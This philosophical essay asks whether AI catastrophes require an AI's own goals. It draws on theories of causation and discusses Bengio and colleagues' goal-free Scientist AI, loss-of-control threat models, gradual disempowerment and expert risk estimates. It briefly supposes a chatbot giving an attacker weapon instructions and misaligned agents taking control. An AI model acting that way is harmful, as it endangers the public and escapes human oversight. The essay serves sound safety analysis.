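The narrow reading covers every possible case, so a single goal-free route that can end in catastrophe refutes it, however unlikely that route is. Its defenders have to show that every route fails. If they are 80% sure of this for each of the six goal-free routes, and their doubts are independent, they should be only 26% sure of the narrow reading. No goal-free system has caused a catastrophe so far, so the case against the narrow reading rests on argument. But the absence of past catastrophes doesn't prove the narrow reading either, because it is a claim about what can happen.

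The wide reading, which counts human and institutional goals, is almost certainly true, but it is true of nearly everything people do. The engineers of a bridge that collapses wanted to get people across a river, and the drivers on it wanted to get home, but the same is true of every bridge that is still standing.

Suppose one bridge in 10,000 will collapse this year. An inspector who asks whether anyone had a goal in building each bridge gets a yes for all 10,000. By Bayes' rule,

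odds after the answer = odds before × P(yes | collapse) / P(yes | no collapse) = odds before × 1

so the inspector has learned nothing. Looking for cracks would be more useful. If 80% of the bridges about to collapse have visible cracks, and only 1% of the others do, finding cracks multiplies the odds by 80 and raises the chance of collapse from 0.01% to about 0.8%.

The wide reading has some content, since it distinguishes AI catastrophes from asteroid impacts. But it can't help anyone choose between two AI systems, because people with goals built both.

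The claim that every catastrophe needs goals is true only if anyone's goals count, including those of the person using an AI system. It therefore doesn't show that a predictor with no goals of its own can't contribute to a catastrophe. That conclusion would follow only if the claim referred to the AI's goals, and the two readings are easy to confuse.

### Oxygen and short circuits

Philosophers of causation have a standard example of the same problem. A house fire needs both an arsonist and oxygen, but we say that only the arsonist caused it. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought our basic idea of a cause is something without which, in the circumstances, the effect would not have happened. This test does not separate the arsonist from the oxygen, because the house would not have burned without either one.

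H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain the difference in *Causation in the Law*, their study of how courts and ordinary people pick out causes. As Lipton (1992) summarises their answer in *Causation Outside the Law*, a cause is usually either a voluntary human act or something abnormal in the circumstances, and everything else the effect needed is a "mere condition". Oxygen is present whether or not a house burns, so it does not make the difference.

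On the wide reading, which counts human and institutional goals, AI disasters need goals in the way that house fires need oxygen. The goals are necessary, but nobody could prevent the disasters by stopping people from wanting things.

But whether a factor is a mere condition can depend on the setting. Hart and Honoré point out that oxygen may well explain a fire in a laboratory that was meant to be oxygen-free. An AI's own goals could play the same role. If every AI system had goals, they would explain little about why one did harm and another did not. Once developers can build systems without goals, the fact that a system has goals may explain why it caused a disaster.

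Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, offers a more exact way to describe this. Suppose experts find that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition: an Insufficient but Necessary part of a combination that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient. The house catches fire exactly when

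(A and X) or Y

where A is the short circuit, X is everything else that the short circuit needs, and Y covers all the other ways for the house to catch fire.

Let A be an AI's own goals, let X be the abilities, affordances and failures of oversight that would let it cause a catastrophe, and let Y be the routes to such a catastrophe that don't involve A. On the narrow reading, Y is empty, so an AI's goals are part of every route. Mackie's example of such a cause is the yellow fever virus, which is part of every way of getting yellow fever, even though immune people can receive the virus and stay well. If even one goal-free route is possible, Y is not empty, and an AI's goals are like a short circuit, which is one of several causes of fire.

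Mackie adds that we always look for a cause within some range of cases, which he calls the causal field. If a man develops skin cancer after a dose of radiation, the radiation may explain why he has cancer now and did not have it before, but not why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Similarly, human goals are present throughout the field of AI systems, so they can't explain why some systems are more dangerous than others. The systems' own goals vary across the field, so they can explain the difference. But if the field contains only goal-free predictors, the difference between a harmless one and a disastrous one has to come from something else, such as a missing guardrail or the number of people who rely on each.

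So a disaster involving an AI with goals would not by itself support the narrow reading. Lipton proposes that a cause must make its effect significantly more likely, and uses an example from Hart and Honoré to show why. A driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. If he hadn't sped, he would have reached the junction at a different moment and missed the lorry. But the speeding made a collision there no more likely, so we don't call it a cause. Now suppose an attacker gets instructions for a weapon from a current chatbot. The chatbot has goals, such as pleasing its user, but they made no difference if a goal-free predictor would have given the same instructions. Today's leading models all have goals of some kind, so goals will be present in almost any AI disaster in the near future, whether or not they contributed to it.

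### Four narrower readings

Some readings of the claim require more than that someone has goals but less than that the AI has them, and one of these readings might be both true and useful. The table shows whether each of four cases meets four proposed requirements. In the shared error case, doctors around the world prescribe a deadly drug on a predictor's advice. The other cases are a pandemic that an attacker engineers with a predictor's help, a coup by a ruler who uses a predictor, and the version of gradual disempowerment that involves only goal-free tools.

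| Proposed requirement | Shared error | Engineered pandemic | Coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone intends the harm | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Someone pursues a goal that conflicts with others' interests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some part of the system resists correction | No | Only before the release | Yes | Usually |
| People lose control to the AI itself | No | No | No | No |

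Catastrophic harm can occur without anyone intending it. The doctors want their patients to live, and a ruler may sincerely believe that the coup will save the country. Bengio and colleagues cite the mass extinction of other species through human activity as a large harm that nobody intended. Gradual disempowerment would be similar, but most people would be among those harmed. A claim that someone must intend the harm would be very informative if it were true, because checking users' intentions would then be enough to prevent catastrophe.

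Intent also raises the question of whether the pandemic is an AI catastrophe at all, since the attacker seems to have caused it. Hart and Honoré describe a man who drops a lit cigarette in some bracken. The flames are about to die out when someone else deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. They say only the second person caused the forest fire. They make an exception when the earlier act creates an opportunity that people are known to exploit, such as leaving a car unlocked in New York. Lipton goes further and thinks even an opportunity people rarely exploit can be a cause, provided it made the harm significantly more likely. By his standard, a predictor is one of the causes of an attack if it makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed, but not if it only repeats what the attacker already knew.

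*Someone pursues a goal that conflicts with others' interests.* The shared error is again a counterexample, because the doctors and their patients want the same thing. The other cases meet the requirement, but this is not very informative because ordinary conduct meets it too. A shopkeeper who would like to charge more has a goal that conflicts with the customers' interests, and so does anyone who applies for a job that someone else wants. Requiring the person to have enough power to override everyone else would make the reading more useful, since it would direct attention to rulers and very large companies. But it would miss the attacker, who may have no power until the virus spreads.

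*Some part of the system resists correction.* This reading is also false, because it leaves out harms that happen too fast to stop or are noticed too late to reverse. In the drug example, doctors would stop prescribing at the first deaths, but by then it would be too late for most of the victims. An attacker has to hide from the police before releasing a virus, but the virus then spreads without anyone's help. Still, this is probably the most useful of the three readings so far, because people can look for resistance before a catastrophe, for instance by checking whether an organisation punishes staff who report faults.

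In none of the four cases do people lose control to the AI itself, so clearly not every catastrophe involves such a loss. A weaker claim is that people can't lose control to an AI unless it has goals. Bengio and colleagues made a similar claim in 2025, writing that removing any one of intelligence, affordances and goals would be enough to reduce "most categories of loss-of-control risk".

The modest claim is mostly true, partly by definition, since an AI that steers towards nothing can hardly take control of anything. But if losing control just means being unable to stop a system, people can lose control of a system by depending on it, as with a predictor that plans medicine deliveries everyone needs. A self-copying computer worm can also be very hard to stop, and it probably doesn't prefer anything. The word "most" in the claim allows for these exceptions. The claim is also informative,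 because it identifies a property that developers can change, but it doesn't cover any of the four cases in the table.

### Drawing the boundary around the user

One way to defend the narrow reading is to count the scaffold and the person using it as part of the AI system. The attacker and the predictor together then have a goal, so the pandemic is no longer a counterexample to the claim.

A formal condition in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper shows what this changes. They call a predictor "consequence-invariant" if

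Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the predictor gives y in context x, and σ is any relabelling of future outcomes that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Suppose two election candidates are so evenly matched that swapping their names is a relabelling of this kind. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answers after the swap, with the names exchanged. Adding code that carries out whatever action is most likely to elect one of them breaks this symmetry.

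The condition is hard to meet even for a predictor on its own. An untrained predictor will almost certainly fail it, and any predictor can fail it if its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the training process, and acknowledge that it is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

Widening the boundary of an AI system to include its users is a serious problem for anyone who wants goal-free AI, because only an AI that nobody used could then be goal-free, and there would be no point in building one. A doctor who asked Scientist AI about a tumour would belong to a goal-directed system, and by the same reasoning a library would become goal-directed whenever someone borrowed a book.

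A defender also can't count the user as part of the system when explaining the pandemic and then leave the user out when describing the product. If the system is only the predictor, it has no goals, and the pandemic counts against the necessity claim. Including the user saves the claim, but then there is no special reason to consider Scientist AI safe.

If human and institutional goals count, the doctors and the predictor in the shared-error case together have a goal, which is to cure patients. The claim is then true of this case, but the goal does nothing to explain the deaths, because the same doctors with the same goal would have saved lives if the predictor had been right about the drug.

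Including the scaffold but not the user is more reasonable, because a loop can keep pursuing a goal after its user has left. With this boundary, the election loop correctly counts as goal-directed. But someone who asks a few questions and acts on the answers needs no loop, so the pandemic and the shared error would still be counterexamples.

The guardrail also falls within this boundary because it favours outcomes with less harm, so even the recommended version of Scientist AI has a goal. Bengio and colleagues can accept this goal, as they can the choice among self-consistent forecasts, because people wrote it down. Their main worry is "learned implicit agency", meaning goals that arise during training without anyone specifying them. The distinction is useful, but it can't save the necessity claim either, because attackers and rulers choose their own goals.

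### Companies and states as agents

A defender could instead count organisations as agents. Gradual disempowerment would then involve agents with goals, namely companies pursuing profit and states pursuing security. The claim would be that a catastrophe requires the goals of some agent other than an individual human. This is narrower than the claim that a catastrophe requires someone's goals.

This depends on whether organisations literally have goals. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups are agents in their own right. A simple vote shows how a group's decision can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose a company will build a factory only if demand will grow and it can afford the loan:

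| | Will demand grow? | Can we afford the loan? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes separately on demand and on the loan, both pass by two to one and the company builds the factory, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The decision seems to belong to the company rather than to most of its directors.

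But a single decision is weaker evidence of a lasting goal, and the directors could change the voting rule tomorrow. Bengio and colleagues suggest a broader test in the 2026 paper. They write that intention has a recognisable statistical signature because it reliably produces outcomes that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. If luck alone gave a company an even chance of making a profit each year, it would make one 20 years in a row about once in a million tries. But among a million such companies, we would expect about one to manage it by luck, and many of the others would have gone bankrupt. Competition can therefore leave behind companies that look purposeful, whether or not they are.

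Large companies also write plans, measure their progress and reward managers who meet targets, so it is probably close to literally true that they want profit. It is much less plausible that a market wants anything, since it has no plan and cannot make decisions. Competition between companies causes much of gradual disempowerment, so the companies' goals explain only part of it.

An organisation that uses an AI without goals still has goals of its own. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed profit and national security among the reasons for the race to build very capable agents. They compared the race with the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. They also argued that competition favours more autonomous AI, so an organisation with a goal-free model has a reason to turn it into an agent.

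A goal-free model could still change how much harm an organisation does. An organisation that can't automate its actions needs staff who may refuse to take part, just as people may refuse to join a coup. But a predictor that never objects can replace analysts who might have opposed a cruel policy. Bengio and colleagues hope safer AI will make it easier for countries to agree on rules, because countries could have many of the benefits without the most acute risks.

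Even if companies and states literally have goals, a lone attacker belongs to neither, so the pandemic would refute this version of the claim. That version would also be of little use to someone designing an AI system, because it concerns the goals of companies and states rather than those of the system.

### The danger a developer can remove

Defenders could drop the universal claim and say they only meant to identify a danger that developers can remove by design. A developer can't do much about an attacker's hatred or a ruler's ambition, but it can try to build a model without goals.

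Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India supports this answer. A peasant might say that drought caused the famine, while an international food agency might blame the government for failing to store grain. Lipton explains that both can be right because they make different comparisons. The drought explains why the famine came this year and not last year, and the lack of stored grain explains why it came to India and not to a country with reserves. Similarly, a developer compares the models it could build, so it has good reason to focus on the AI's goals. A government that compares countries using the same models would have more reason to look at security, regulation and who holds power.

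This is a good answer, and it doesn't depend on the necessity claim. In Mackie's terms, removing A eliminates "A and X" but leaves Y. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that depends on an AI's goals, and an independent 3% chance of one that doesn't. The total risk is about 8%, and removing the goals reduces it to 3%. If the figures were swapped, removing the goals would reduce it only to 5%. The necessity claim is false in both cases, but removing the goals eliminates most of the risk in the first and less than half in the second.

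In practice, developers may not be able to remove the danger completely. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Nobody knows the real values, but if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

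The remaining risk might also grow. If people trust goal-free systems more and use them for more decisions, the 3% in the example could rise to 5%, and the total would fall from 8% to 5% rather than to 3%. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that dealing with misuse, or with people turning Scientist AI into an agent, would require laws and international treaties as well as technical measures.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the risks. Assuming companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts on average saw about a 17% chance of a catastrophe from AI misalignment between 2025 and 2030, 21% from people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% from the concentration of power. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, their estimates fell to 9%, 12% and 11%.

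These figures can't be added or subtracted, because a single event could belong to several categories. The study has another category, "dangerous capabilities", for harms that could come from misuse, misalignment or accident, and it is unclear how much of that risk would remain if AI systems had no goals. But the experts seem to expect serious danger from people who use AI deliberately, and removing the AI's goals would not prevent that.

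The percentages may still understate the value of removing goals. The top level of the study's scale has no upper limit, so it doesn't distinguish a disaster that kills two million people from one that kills everyone. If misaligned agents are much more likely than the other dangers to cause extinction, preventing them could be worth more than the similar percentages suggest.
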